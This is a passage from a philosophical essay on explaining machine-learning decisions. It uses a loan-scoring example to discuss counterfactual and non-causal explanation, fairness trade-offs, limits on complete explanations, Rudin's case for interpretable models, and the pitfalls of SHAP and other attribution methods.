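Kasirzadeh (2021) objects in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations* that there is no clear way to keep contradictions out of such suppositions, that their consequences are sometimes impossible to trace, and that they add nothing to the explanation. The cicada example illustrates the first two problems. If 2 × 6 is 13 but 6 + 6 is still 12, doubling a number is no longer the same as adding it to itself. One could give up that rule, but a predator that appears every six years will still appear in years 6 and 12, and it is hard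 to see why it should appear in year 13.

Explaining a loan decision doesn't require any of this. "If the form had said South, the score would have been 0.90" involves a different entry on a form, which is possible, and leaves the function unchanged. The engineer can check it by running the model. Buijsman notes that this is quite different from evaluating a counterfactual in pure mathematics.

### The problem of direction

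Causal explanation runs only from cause to effect, but an equation can be solved in either direction. Anyone who knows the applicant's income, debts and score can solve the model's equation for her postcode. "Had her score been 0.90, her postcode would have been South" therefore seems as true as "Had her postcode been South, her score would have been 0.90", even though her score does not explain where she lives.

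Baron and colleagues answered in 2020 that the backward claims are indeterminate. Her form always determines her score, but if a higher income would also have raised the score to 0.90, a score of 0.90 does not determine what the form would have contained.

Lange (2019), in *Asymmetries as a Challenge to Counterfactual Accounts of Non-Causal Explanation*, argues that counterfactual dependence can be symmetrical even where explanation is not, and that several attempts to identify what else explanation requires fail. If a stone breaks a window, it seems true that nobody would have thrown the stone had the window not broken, because the alternatives, such as bulletproof glass, would depart further from what happened. With enough detail, one can also calculate backward to a definite answer. When a mother shares 23 strawberries among three children, each child gets 7 and 2 are left over, and one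 can work back from these numbers to the 23.

Buijsman points out that learned models make this worse, because engineers have written programs to do such backward calculations. Given a desired output, a counterfactual search looks for the input closest to the original that would produce it. If the program's measure of distance treats a new postcode as a smaller change than a higher income, the search returns "South", which removes the indeterminacy. Buijsman expects that one could even recover the training data from a finished model, given its starting values and the exact training procedure.

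Buijsman infers the direction of causation from the order of execution. Any machine must have the training data before it can fit a model's parameters, and the input before it can compute the output. Overwriting the input changes the output, but replacing an output of 0.80 with 0.90 in the machine's memory at the end of the run does not change the postcode on the form.

This gives the right direction, but it relies on the machines that the original argument set aside. Buijsman acknowledges this and proposes to "rely on the asymmetry of causation in these concrete implementations". Geiger, Harding and Icard go further and define implementation itself in terms of interventions. The function alone doesn't determine the direction. Engineers have built invertible networks, in which each output comes from exactly one input and the same parameters can compute either from the other. In these networks,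 which one explains the other depends on how someone ran the network.

Wayne (2021), in *Explanatory asymmetry in non-causal explanation*, looks for an explanation's direction in its theoretical context, and *The Narrow Ontic Counterfactual Account of Distinctively Mathematical Explanation* makes direction a test that any account must pass. But if explanations of a model's outputs get their direction from causes in a machine, calling them non-causal achieves little.

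### Constraints that training cannot remove

The case for non-causal explanation is stronger when no particular machine or run matters. Nobody can divide 23 whole strawberries equally among three children, however they try, because 23 is not divisible by three. Philosophers call this explanation by constraint, because a mathematical fact rules out every other outcome. Buijsman offers two examples from machine learning, one about fairness and one about why large networks do well on new data.

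The fairness example comes from Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Suppose a lender scores two groups of borrowers by their risk of default. The theorem concerns three requirements:

- Calibration: of the people in either group with a score of 0.3, 30% default, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance among those who repay: their average score is the same in both groups.
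- Balance among those who default: their average score is the same in both groups.

No score can satisfy all three unless the groups have the same default rate or the score is perfect. The reason takes only a few lines. Let p be the share of a group that defaults, x the average score of those who repay, and y the average score of those who default. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to p, so:

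(1 − p)x + py = p, and therefore x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p)

If half of one group defaults, x = 1 − y. If a fifth of the other group defaults, x = (1 − y)/4. Balance requires the same x and y in both groups, and both equations then hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means that every defaulter scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. (Buijsman's summary gives different requirements: equal shares of positive predictions, equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates. These also conflict when default rates differ, unless the model flags defaulters and repayers equally often.)

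Chouldechova derived a related identity for yes-or-no predictions in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Here a model flags the applicants it expects to default. Its precision is the share of flagged applicants who would default, its miss rate is the share of defaulters it fails to flag, and its false-positive rate is the share of repayers it flags by mistake. For any group,

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

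If each group has 1,000 people, and the model's precision is 0.8 and its miss rate 0.2 in both, then in the group where half default it flags 400 of the 500 defaulters. They make up 80% of everyone it flags in that group, so it also flags 100 of the 500 repayers, a false-positive rate of 0.2. In the group where a fifth default, it flags 160 of the 200 defaulters and 40 of the 800 repayers, a false-positive rate of 0.05. A borrower who repays is four times as likely to be flagged by mistake in the first group as in the second.

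No optimiser or network could remove this gap while the other figures stay the same. The lender could equalise the false-positive rates, but only by accepting unequal precision or unequal miss rates. The identity explains why the lender faces this choice, but not why more people default in one group than in the other, which is a causal question about borrowers.

The problem of direction comes up again here. One can use a false-positive rate of 0.05 and the other two figures to calculate that a fifth of the group defaults, but the model's mistakes do not explain the defaults. Buijsman concedes that the order of execution cannot supply the direction of an explanation that uses a theorem, because a theorem has no steps for a machine to carry out, and accepts that direction may have different sources in different kinds of explanation. The counterfactual "Had the groups defaulted at the same rate,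 their false-positive rates would have been equal" is easy to understand, but "Had the theorem been false" requires supposing something impossible, and Kasirzadeh's objections apply to it.

The other example starts from a puzzle. A network with many more parameters than it has training examples could memorise them, and one might expect it to do badly on anything new. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) proposed an explanation based on the information bottleneck, a trade-off between compression and prediction. If X is the input, Y the outcome and T the activity of a layer, the best trade-off minimises

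I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

where I measures how much one variable reveals about another, and β sets how much prediction matters relative to compression. In small networks, they observed that the layers first gained information about the outcome and later lost information about the input, while keeping most of what was useful for prediction. On their account, this second phase discards accidental details of the training examples. Buijsman infers that without it the networks would have overfitted much more.

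Saxe, Bansal and colleagues tested that idea in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018) by changing the networks. The original networks mostly used tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. As the weights grow during training, more of a layer's values end up near those limits. Sorting the values into bins then puts most of them in the same few bins, which shows up as a loss of information. When Saxe and colleagues used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, they found no compression phase, yet the networks still did well on new data.

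Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) built an invertible network that kept all the information about a photograph until its final classification step. It classified new photographs about as accurately as comparable networks that discard information, so networks evidently don't need this kind of compression to generalise. It is still unclear how common compression is, because Chelombiev and colleagues (2019) found it in some ReLU networks by measuring information differently.

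The trade-off is mathematical, but whether it explains the success of real networks is an empirical question, which researchers have investigated by intervening on those networks. The fairness theorem is therefore a much better example of explanation by constraint.

### What difference the dispute makes

The dispute makes no difference to most questions about a model's outputs. Buijsman could run the model again and tell the applicant that a South postcode would have raised her score to 0.90, and so could Erasmus and colleagues. Buijsman counts it as an advantage that existing methods, including those borrowed from causal inference, can still be used under the changed interpretation.

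The distinction between the mathematical function and the system that runs it matters more when someone contests a particular decision, such as a refused loan. Running a copy of the lender's model on a laptop shows what the function outputs for the applicant's form. To show that this output is why she was refused, the lender also needs records of which version ran that day, what inputs it received and whether anything went wrong.

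When error rates differ between groups, it makes sense to check whether arithmetic accounts for the difference before looking for a cause in the data or the code. If half of one group and a fifth of the other default, and the model has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 for both, the false-positive rates must be 0.2 and 0.05. If an audit finds 0.3 and 0.05 instead, with the same default rates, then the precision or the miss rate must differ between the groups, possibly because of how the lender trained the model.

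## Whether complexity puts a model beyond explanation

The loan model has three inputs, so an engineer can quickly find out how each one affects the applicant's score. A language model may have billions of parameters, but Erasmus and colleagues deny that a model can become too complicated to explain. Grimsley holds that deep networks can't be explained causally, and that the non-causal explanations proposed so far also fail. Páez holds that nobody can give a true account of why such a network produced a particular output, except in a sense so weak that it is trivial. To judge between these views, it helps to separate what people can't do to a network from what they can do but whose results they couldn't understand.

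### Explaining without understanding

Erasmus and colleagues defend an "indefeasibility thesis" that adding complexity to an explanation of something does not make that thing any less explainable. They check it against four accounts of explanation. On Hempel's deductive account, the outcome must be deducible from laws and facts. For example, a steel ball on a table moves because magnets attract ferrous metals and someone has brought a magnet near. Adding the magnet's distance, the table's friction and the laws that govern the force would make the explanation harder to follow, but the ball's movement could still be deduced from it. On Hempel's statistical account, new facts may raise or lower the probability of the outcome, but the explanation is still an argument from statistics to a particular case. On the two accounts that cite causal processes or mechanisms, extra parts give a longer explanation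 of the same kind.

Erasmus and colleagues explain the mammogram network's output by listing every weight and connection, the value of each pixel, and the rule that an image goes into the most probable class. The classification then follows by arithmetic. Nobody could take in such a list, but they count this as a failure of understanding, not of explanation. They cite several philosophers who hold that understanding requires an explanation plus something that depends on the person, such as grasping the explanation. People can therefore have explanations that they don't understand, as students often do.

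The thesis is only that a longer explanation is still an explanation, so it needs an explanation to start from. A network with two nodes (the units that make up its layers) provides one, because anyone can follow the arithmetic from the inputs to the output and see what would have changed the result. Adding a third node doesn't seem to stop this account from being an explanation, and neither does adding the millionth. The reasoning resembles the puzzle about a heap of sand, which never seems to stop being a heap when someone removes one grain. Those who think that an explanation has to suit its audience can reply that an account can gradually stop being an explanation, just as a heap can gradually stop being a heap. To that extent the dispute is about the word "explanation", and the thesis doesn't show that a refused applicant could get anything she can use.

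Yunus Prasetya's objection draws on Philip Kitcher's view that science explains by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument. A list of one network's weights may explain only that network's outputs, so it unifies very little for the amount of material it adds. In *Interpretability and Unification* (2022), Erasmus and Brunet answer that an unimpressive explanation is still an explanation. They also point out that research on networks has unifying patterns of its own. For example, gradient descent, the gradual lowering of the loss during training, helps explain many different networks. That is a good answer for the research field, but it doesn't explain why a particular network gave a particular applicant 0.80.

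### Changing one node at a time

Grimsley starts from Woodward's requirement that an intervention be surgical, meaning it affects the outcome only through the variable it changes. Researchers who study diet and lifespan, for instance, have to control for income, or they may mistake the effects of wealth for the effects of food. Grimsley argues that no intervention on a deep network can meet this requirement, because the value of one node "cannot be disentangled" from the values of the others. If so, nobody can find out what the output depends on, and causal explanation fails.

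The value that a node takes on a particular run is its activation. Activations do depend on one another, but the program that runs the network stores them as ordinary numbers, and an engineer can overwrite any one of them. Take a tiny network with inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2:

a = x₁ + x₂

b = max(0, a − 2)

output = a + 3b

Without intervention, it gives a = 3, b = 1 and an output of 6. If the engineer overwrites b with 0, the output falls to 3, and the inputs and a don't change. If the engineer overwrites a with 5 instead, b rises to 3 and the output to 14. The experiment is still valid when b changes, because b lies on the path from a to the output, and Woodward's definition of an intervention allows such variables to change. To find the effect of a that doesn't pass through b, the engineer can set a to 5 and hold b at 1, which gives an output of 8.

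The same procedure works in a network of any size, and researchers regularly use it on language models. Grimsley accepts that researchers could intervene surgically on attention weights in the 2019 experiments but denies that anyone could do so in the rest of the network. It is hard to see why, since the attention weights, like the values elsewhere in the network, are numbers that the program computes and stores as it runs. This makes it much easier to intervene on a network than on human diets.

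Grimsley's other reason is that a deep network has too many nodes for people to follow a full account of their relationships. This is true, and faster computers wouldn't solve the problem. Testing nodes one at a time takes one run per node, but nodes can also matter in combination. Just 300 nodes, each switched on or off, have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

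However, explaining one output doesn't require all these combinations. Citing the applicant's postcode meets Woodward's standard even if nobody has looked inside the model. Grimsley argues from complexity to the absence of causal explanation by defining a system as non-interpretable if nobody can establish a pattern of counterfactual dependence for it. This definition implies that non-interpretable systems have no causal explanation, but it doesn't show that any actual network is non-interpretable. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take nearly the opposite view, that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand, though experiments are needed to show how often they succeed.

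Grimsley has better arguments against some of the non-causal alternatives. One comes from Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl, who had one program play the video game Frogger and trained another to comment on its moves. The second program learned from people who had explained their own moves in similar situations, so its comments sounded reasonable but did not report what the first program had computed. It also needed explaining itself. Mathematical explanation seems more promising to Grimsley, but someone who asks how a classifier tells strawberries from bananas is asking partly about fruit. A third idea is that models can explain things, as simplified models do throughout science. But here the model is the thing that needs explaining. (The conflict between fairness requirements avoids the objection about fruit, because it is clear which facts about borrowers the numbers stand for.)

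### Which parameters produced the output

Páez argues that the thesis of Erasmus and colleagues is trivial if an explanation is whatever produced the output, known or unknown, since every output then has one. If an explanation is instead a text that truthfully describes what produced the output, Páez thinks the thesis is false, because nobody can supply such a text for a deep network. Erasmus and colleagues clearly mean texts. They reject the view that explanations are things in the world, arguing that people who call for explainable AI are not asking for those.

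Páez gives two reasons why there can be no such text. The first is that even if people could see all the parameters, they could not make sense of how they relate to the input features. This is a point about understanding, since a list of numbers can be accurate even if nobody knows what each number is for. The second reason, which would be more serious, is that there is "no direct access to the hidden layers", the layers between the input and the output, so nobody can check whether a description of them is true.

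The argument for this relies on the fact that deep networks are usually not identifiable. A model is identifiable if a large enough set of training data would rule out all but one setting of its parameters. Suppose a network's output is 2p + 3q, where p and q are the activations of two nodes in the same layer. Swapping the two nodes, along with all their connections, changes the list of parameters but not the output for any input. A layer of ten nodes can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and no amount of data could distinguish between them. Páez concludes that nobody can verify which of the many equivalent models generated an output.

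But this shows only that nobody can work out the parameters from the data. The lender doesn't need to. Many settings would have fitted its records equally well, but it deployed one of them, and a developer can open the model file, read any weight and compute the score step by step. Confusing two networks that differ only in the order of their nodes would also matter little, because they give the same output for every input. "A South postcode would have raised her score" is therefore true of both or of neither.

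It matters more when equally accurate models disagree about individuals. Suppose the lender had started training from different random values and got a network that was just as accurate overall but gave the applicant 0.86, enough for her to receive the loan. The records of past borrowers therefore don't fully explain why she was refused, because the same records could have led to the opposite decision. A full explanation has to mention the starting values, or at least which network the lender chose. Páez says of a bank's model that the same features might not give the same predictions when provided with the same inputs. This can be true of two networks trained on the same data, but a single trained network of this kind always gives the same prediction for the same inputs.

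An applicant, or an official who can only submit forms and read the scores, cannot inspect the weights and has to trust the lender about which model it used. The obstacle for such people is mainly secrecy. A lender could keep a simple formula secret too, although outsiders could reconstruct it more easily from its outputs.

Páez's objection about Hempel is stronger. Hempel required laws to be general, not just summaries of particular facts, and a description of one lender's network looks much more like a set of particular facts than like a law of nature. Woodward's account doesn't need laws, and Páez wonders why Erasmus and colleagues didn't use it. They left it out because they thought it made whether something is an explanation depend partly on whether it is satisfying. But their thesis is at least as plausible on Woodward's account, since a claim such as "If the form had said South, the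 score would have been 0.90" can be true even of a model with a billion parameters.

A developer can give a true explanatory text for a deep network, but it would be practically useless because it would be too long to read or remember. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, estimate that someone who read English day and night would get through about 4 billion bits in a year. A network with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes up 16 billion bits in a common format, so reading it would take four years. The record for memorising digits of pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

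Reading the weights may also be the wrong approach. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, accepts that engineers could in theory reproduce any decision and inspect it at any level of detail, but argues that parameters and activations are neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation. Physicists can model the flow of a fluid without considering its particles. Sarkar adds that people can use only so much information, so explanations have to leave out more as models grow. This raises the question of whether a large network might have a complete description short enough to read.

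### A limit on complete explanations

In May 2026, Suzuki and Wang proved that four things cannot all hold at once: the task is complex, the model performs well, its explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful. They use shortness in place of interpretability, which is hard to define. A short text may still be baffling, but one that is too long to read can't be interpretable. The theorem is an inequality:

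−log₂ Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

The terms are as follows:

- x is an input and y is an output, such as a question and a good answer to it.
- Q(y | x) is the probability that the model produces y when given x. Its negative logarithm, the log-perplexity, measures how badly the model does, in bits. It is 0 if the model is certain to produce y, and 3 if the probability is 1/8.
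- e is a completely faithful explanation of how the model behaves on x. This means that a fixed program can use e to calculate the model's probability for any output, as precisely as anyone likes.
- |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, and L is the largest number of bits that a character takes up. For ASCII, a basic set of letters, digits and punctuation marks, L is 7.
- C(y | x) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints y when given x.
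- c is a constant. It depends on the programming language and on the rule for reading explanations, but not on the model, x or y.

The inequality also holds on average over many inputs and outputs when each input has its own explanation. An explanation of the whole model must be at least as long as the longest of these, up to a constant.

The proof turns the explanation into a program that prints y. Since the explanation determines the probability of every output, a standard data compression method can give each output a code, with shorter codes for more probable outputs. The code for y takes about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits. The explanation, this code and a fixed decoding program are together enough to print y, so their total length is at least that of the shortest program that prints y. The second logarithm in the inequality accounts for marking where the explanation ends, and c accounts for the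 decoding program.

For example, suppose an answer has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the model's log-perplexity is 3,000 bits. If we ignore the constant, the explanation has to account for the other 7,000 bits. The second logarithm covers about 26 of them, and the rest require about 1,000 ASCII characters. If a better model reduced the log-perplexity to 1,000 bits, its explanation would need almost 1,300 characters.

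The theorem applies to simplified substitutes too. In the same example, a text of 100 characters has at most 700 bits, so any model that it describes completely must have a log-perplexity of at least about 9,280 bits, compared with 3,000 for the original. A model with such a short complete description must therefore perform much worse.

But a person can read 1,000 characters in about a minute, so these figures don't put the original model beyond explanation. The theorem rules out a readable explanation only when the gap between complexity and log-perplexity is far larger than it is here.

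### When the limit has force

The length of the output limits the gap. A program can always print y by containing a copy of it, so C(y | x) exceeds the length of y by at most a constant. A lender's yes or no is one bit, which is negligible next to that constant, so the theorem sets no useful limit on explanations of a single refusal. It is more relevant to systems that produce essays or pictures.

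*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) shows that, even for models with short outputs, a perfect explanation of the whole model can't be simpler than the shortest program that computes the same function. This is almost true by definition, because a perfect explanation determines every output and so can itself serve as such a program. But the shortest program may be far shorter than the file of parameters. For example, for people with the applicant's income and debts, the loan model gives 0.80 in North and 0.90 in South. That sentence completely describes the model's scores for this group, whether the lender computes them with a small formula or a network with a million parameters.

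Noise can make an output complex without making the model hard to explain. Suppose the task is to predict 10,000 tosses of a fair coin. The sequence will almost certainly have a complexity of about 10,000 bits, since there is no shorter way to write it down. But the best possible model gives every sequence the same probability, so its log-perplexity is also 10,000 bits. This accounts for all of the complexity, so "each toss is fair" is a complete explanation. Much of the complexity of ordinary text may also come from noise, because there are many good ways to word the same answer.

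The theorem applies most strongly when an output is complex but predictable. Suzuki and Wang's extreme case is a task with only one correct output, a long string that no short program can print. A model can produce this string every time, with a log-perplexity of zero, only if its parameters store the string in some form. A complete explanation must then contain the string too. A similar argument applies to a language model that has memorised many facts.

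Nobody can calculate how strongly the theorem applies to a real system, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Compressing a text gives an upper limit on its complexity, but an undiscovered pattern could always make the true value lower. The figure of 10,000 bits in the example is therefore an assumption. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge the problem. They hypothesize that no short program can write text well enough, because no program did so before large language models. The theorem also ignores running time, so even a short explanation might take years to work through.

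The theorem's most important restriction is that it covers only complete faithfulness. "With a South postcode she would have scored 0.90" is short and entirely true, but it isn't completely faithful in Suzuki and Wang's sense, because nobody could use it to calculate the score of an applicant with different debts. They recommend that explanations cover only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the purpose, and that governance assume explanations will never be completely faithful. This advice is sensible for chatbots, but an incomplete explanation can still be true.

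### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that "explanations must be wrong". She uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the original. If it were completely faithful, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a user can't tell which cases those are.

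This argument anticipates the later theorems, and it is right about imitations, because a model that answers every input must be wrong somewhere if it differs from the original at all. The argument doesn't extend to a statement about one applicant's postcode, which makes no claim about other cases. Rudin's standard is stricter in one way than Suzuki and Wang's, which covers only inputs and outputs unless someone adds internal states to the output. For Rudin, an imitation may match every output and still be unfaithful because it uses different features. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a secret program that American courts use to predict rearrest, with a formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

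Rudin proposes using models that people can read in the first place, at least for high-stakes decisions. An interpretable model, in this sense, has a restricted form that suits its subject, such as a short list of rules or a formula in which a higher income can never lower the score. Such a model provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must predict less accurately. The evidence comes mostly from tables of data with meaningful columns. Three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks make an error in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed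 by at most 1% in performance on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the results helped the team more, because it revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

Critics doubt that this generalises. Grimsley writes that readable models are usually less effective than complex ones. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that scientists can learn from models they can't fully see into, as long as they test what they learn against evidence. It compares such models to human experts, who perform reliably and rationalise their decisions afterwards. Fleisher treats understanding as the basic aim, and Páez thinks a simplified model that is "true enough" can provide it. These are good reasons to study complex models with imperfect tools, but weaker reasons to use such a model to decide who gets parole when three rules would perform as well.

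Suzuki and Wang's theorem helps show where Rudin's advice will work. A readable model is its own complete explanation, so if a task is complex even after allowing for noise, a readable model has to perform worse. Writing essays is probably such a task, and nobody has built a model that writes good essays and that people can read in full. Rudin denies only that accuracy and readability must always conflict. She says that some high-stakes task might require a black box, though none had come up in work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance.

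Predicting whether borrowers repay seems well suited to a readable model, since the data are tabular and the outcome is a noisy yes or no. The lender could probably replace a network with a printed table of points for income, debts and postcode. The applicant could then see that she was refused the loan because she lives in North, but she would not learn from the table why people in North default more often.

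## What post-hoc explanations say about the model and about the world

A lender that keeps its network instead of replacing it with a table of points will probably explain refusals with a post-hoc method, which works on the finished model without changing it. Such methods usually need only the model and some data, so at best they show what the model does, but people often read the results as facts about borrowers. Even readers who take the results as facts about the model can easily misread them, because methods with similar names can measure different things.

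### Shares of a prediction

Many feature attribution methods, including SHAP, use Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley proposed these in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. In XAI the players are the inputs, and the amount to divide is the gap between the model's output for one case and its average output. An analyst adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and notes how much the expected output changes at each step. An input's Shapley value is the average of its changes over all orders:

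φⱼ = Σ_T [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T)]

Here n is the number of inputs, the sum covers every set T of inputs that leaves out input j, and v(T) is the expected output when only the inputs in T have their actual values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in T come before j. The Shapley values of all the inputs add up to the gap between the model's output and its expected output.

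Suppose the lender compares the applicant with the people who share her income and debts, half of whom live in each district. Their average score is 0.85 and hers is 0.80. Only postcode varies within this group, so the Shapley value for her postcode is the whole difference, −0.05. But a South postcode would have raised her score by 0.10. A Shapley value is a feature's share of the difference between her score and an average, and it need not equal the effect of any change she could make to the form.

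### Inputs that always agree

The formula doesn't specify how to calculate v(T), which requires substitute values for the inputs that the analyst has not yet added. The choice of these values makes no difference when the inputs are independent, but it can change the result completely when they aren't.

Suppose a model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ ignores x₂, but x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, as if a form asked for the same figure twice. Both are 1 in half of all cases and −1 in the rest, so the average output is 0. For someone with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the output is 1, which leaves a difference of 1 from the average to divide between the two inputs.

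The interventional version sets the inputs in T to their actual values and draws the others from the whole population. The conditional version draws the others only from cases that match on T. If the analyst starts with x₂ = 1, the interventional version still averages x₁ over the population and gets 0. In the conditional version, every matching case has x₁ = 1, so the expected output rises to 1.

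| Order of adding inputs | Interventional (x₁, x₂) | Conditional (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| x₂, then x₁ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Average | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the interventional version measures how the prediction would change if someone forced an input to a baseline value, while the conditional version measures how the expected prediction changes once someone observes the input. These correspond to "doing" and "seeing" in Pearl's hierarchy. A list of scores doesn't show which version produced it.

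SHAP's inventors, Lundberg and Lee, proposed the conditional version in 2017 but approximated it with the interventional one, which is easier to compute. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that this was a mistake, because the interventional version was the right quantity to compute. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers fed into the program. However the real features affect one another, the numbers cause the output, and an engineer can change one number without changing the others. In an example like the one above, they show that the conditional version gives a score to an input that the model ignores.

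They are right if the aim is to learn which features the model uses. The models x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 all give the same outputs on these data, and the conditional version gives (0.5, 0.5) for each. The interventional version gives (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), so only the interventional version distinguishes the models.

But some people want to know what information influences a decision, even indirectly. If postcode is a close stand-in for ethnicity, an official may want ethnicity to get a score even though the model never uses it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reports this defence of the conditional version. It also describes a drawback of the interventional version, which has to run the model on combinations that never occur. In the example, it needs the output for x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1. A real lender's model might have to assess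 an application for a large loan with a tiny monthly repayment. The model wasn't trained on such applications, so its outputs for them may not be sensible, yet they affect the feature scores for ordinary applicants.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) presents another version, which accounts for how the features affect one another in the world. Suppose x₁ causes x₂. Setting x₂ to 1 then does not change x₁, and the scores are (1, 0). If x₂ causes x₁ instead, setting x₂ to 1 also sets x₁ to 1, and the scores are (0.5, 0.5). The model and the data are identical in both cases, so the analyst has to get the direction of causation from another source.

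### An input that helps but predicts nothing

A model can also use an input that has no connection with what it predicts. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a pair of examples, which come down to this. The target z is 1 or −1. One input measures it with a disturbance d, and the other records only the disturbance, which is independent of the target:

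x₁ = z + d

x₂ = d

On its own, x₂ predicts z no better than chance. But the best model is x₁ − x₂, which removes the disturbance and recovers z exactly. An input like x₂ is called a suppressor variable. For instance, a disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may still need a patient's age to determine whether a reading is high.

If z = 1 and d = 3, then x₁ = 4, x₂ = 3 and the output is 1. When d averages zero, the interventional Shapley values are 4 for x₁ and −3 for x₂. Because x₂ is unrelated to the outcome, it would be wrong to read the −3 as evidence that x₂ lowers the chance of a positive outcome.

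*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes popular methods in a slightly more general case, where x₁ contains the target plus noise and x₂ contains only noise that is correlated with the noise in x₁. The best linear model gives x₂ a weight of −c × s₁/s₂ times the weight on x₁, where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise. If the correlation is 0.8 and the noise in x₁ is three times as large as in x₂, the uninformative input has 2.4 times the weight of the informative one in absolute value. Looking only at the inputs with the highest scores therefore doesn't exclude inputs that contain only noise.

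| Method | What it measures | Does the suppressor get a score? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the output changes with the input | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | The gradient along a path from a baseline case, times the distance | Yes |
| LIME | The slopes of a simple linear model fitted around one case | Yes |
| SHAP, both versions | The input's share of the distance from the average output | Yes |
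| Permutation importance | The accuracy lost when someone shuffles the input | Yes |
| Partial dependence plot | The average output as someone varies the input | Yes |
| Counterfactual explanation | The smallest change that reverses the decision | Yes |
| M-plot | The average output among cases that share a value of the input | No |
| FIRM | How much the M-plot's average varies | No |
| Pattern | The covariance between the input and the output | No |

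The last three succeed because they use the data to check whether the output varies with the input from case to case. In the simple example the output equals z, so it doesn't vary with x₂. Simulations in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already found the problem in several popular methods, including SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. These studies show that the failure is possible and systematic, but not how often it matters. According to the 2021 paper, the extent of the problem in practice is hard to estimate, and the 2023 derivations cover a linear problem with two inputs.

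The score for x₂ correctly reflects how the model's output depends on x₂ when the other input is fixed, but it is misleading about the world. If an engineer changes the second entry from 3 to 2 and leaves the first alone, the output rises from 1 to 2. If the disturbance itself fell from 3 to 2, however, x₁ would also fall, from 4 to 3, and the output would stay at 1. Faithfulness tests that delete an input and check for a loss of accuracy can't detect this problem, because the model is less accurate without x₂.

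Haufe and colleagues hold that an attribution score should indicate at least a statistical association between the input and the target, since people use attributions to judge whether a model is sound, to find new scientific hypotheses and to choose what to change. That is too strict for an engineer who only wants to know which inputs the program needs, but it is reasonable for the uses they list. A hiring model might give weight to an applicant's sex to remove its influence from a biased test score. A high attribution score for sex would then look like discrimination, even though the model is correcting for the test's bias. Similarly, *Feature salience* (2026) warns that attributions alone can't show whether a model uses a watermark on an image as a clue to the answer or subtracts it as a nuisance.

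Switching to a readable model doesn't help, since x₁ − x₂ is about as readable as a model can be. The reader also needs to know where the inputs come from. *cc-Shapley* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the causal graph, in which both z and the disturbance d cause x₁. Although d is independent of z, it becomes informative about z once x₁ is known. For example, if x₁ = 4, then d = 3 means that z = 1, and d = 5 means that z = −1.

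### Real causes with low scores

The opposite error is at least as easy to make. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated 20,000 hospital patients, using causal relations that they had chosen themselves, and trained a model to predict kidney disease. It performed well: in 100,000 further simulated patients, it ranked a random patient with the disease above a random one without it 80% of the time. They then computed SHAP values from smoking, hypertension, age and insulin prescriptions. Three of these four inputs would have misled anyone looking for causes:

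- Smoking caused the disease by raising blood pressure, but it came last in the ranking. Once the model has a patient's blood pressure, smoking adds little.
- Age increased the risk of the disease, but higher ages lowered the predicted risk. Both age and kidney disease put people in hospital, so among patients who were already there, the younger ones were more likely to have the disease.
- Insulin had no effect on the disease, but it was the strongest predictor of the four. Diabetes caused both the disease and the prescriptions, and the data did not include diabetes.

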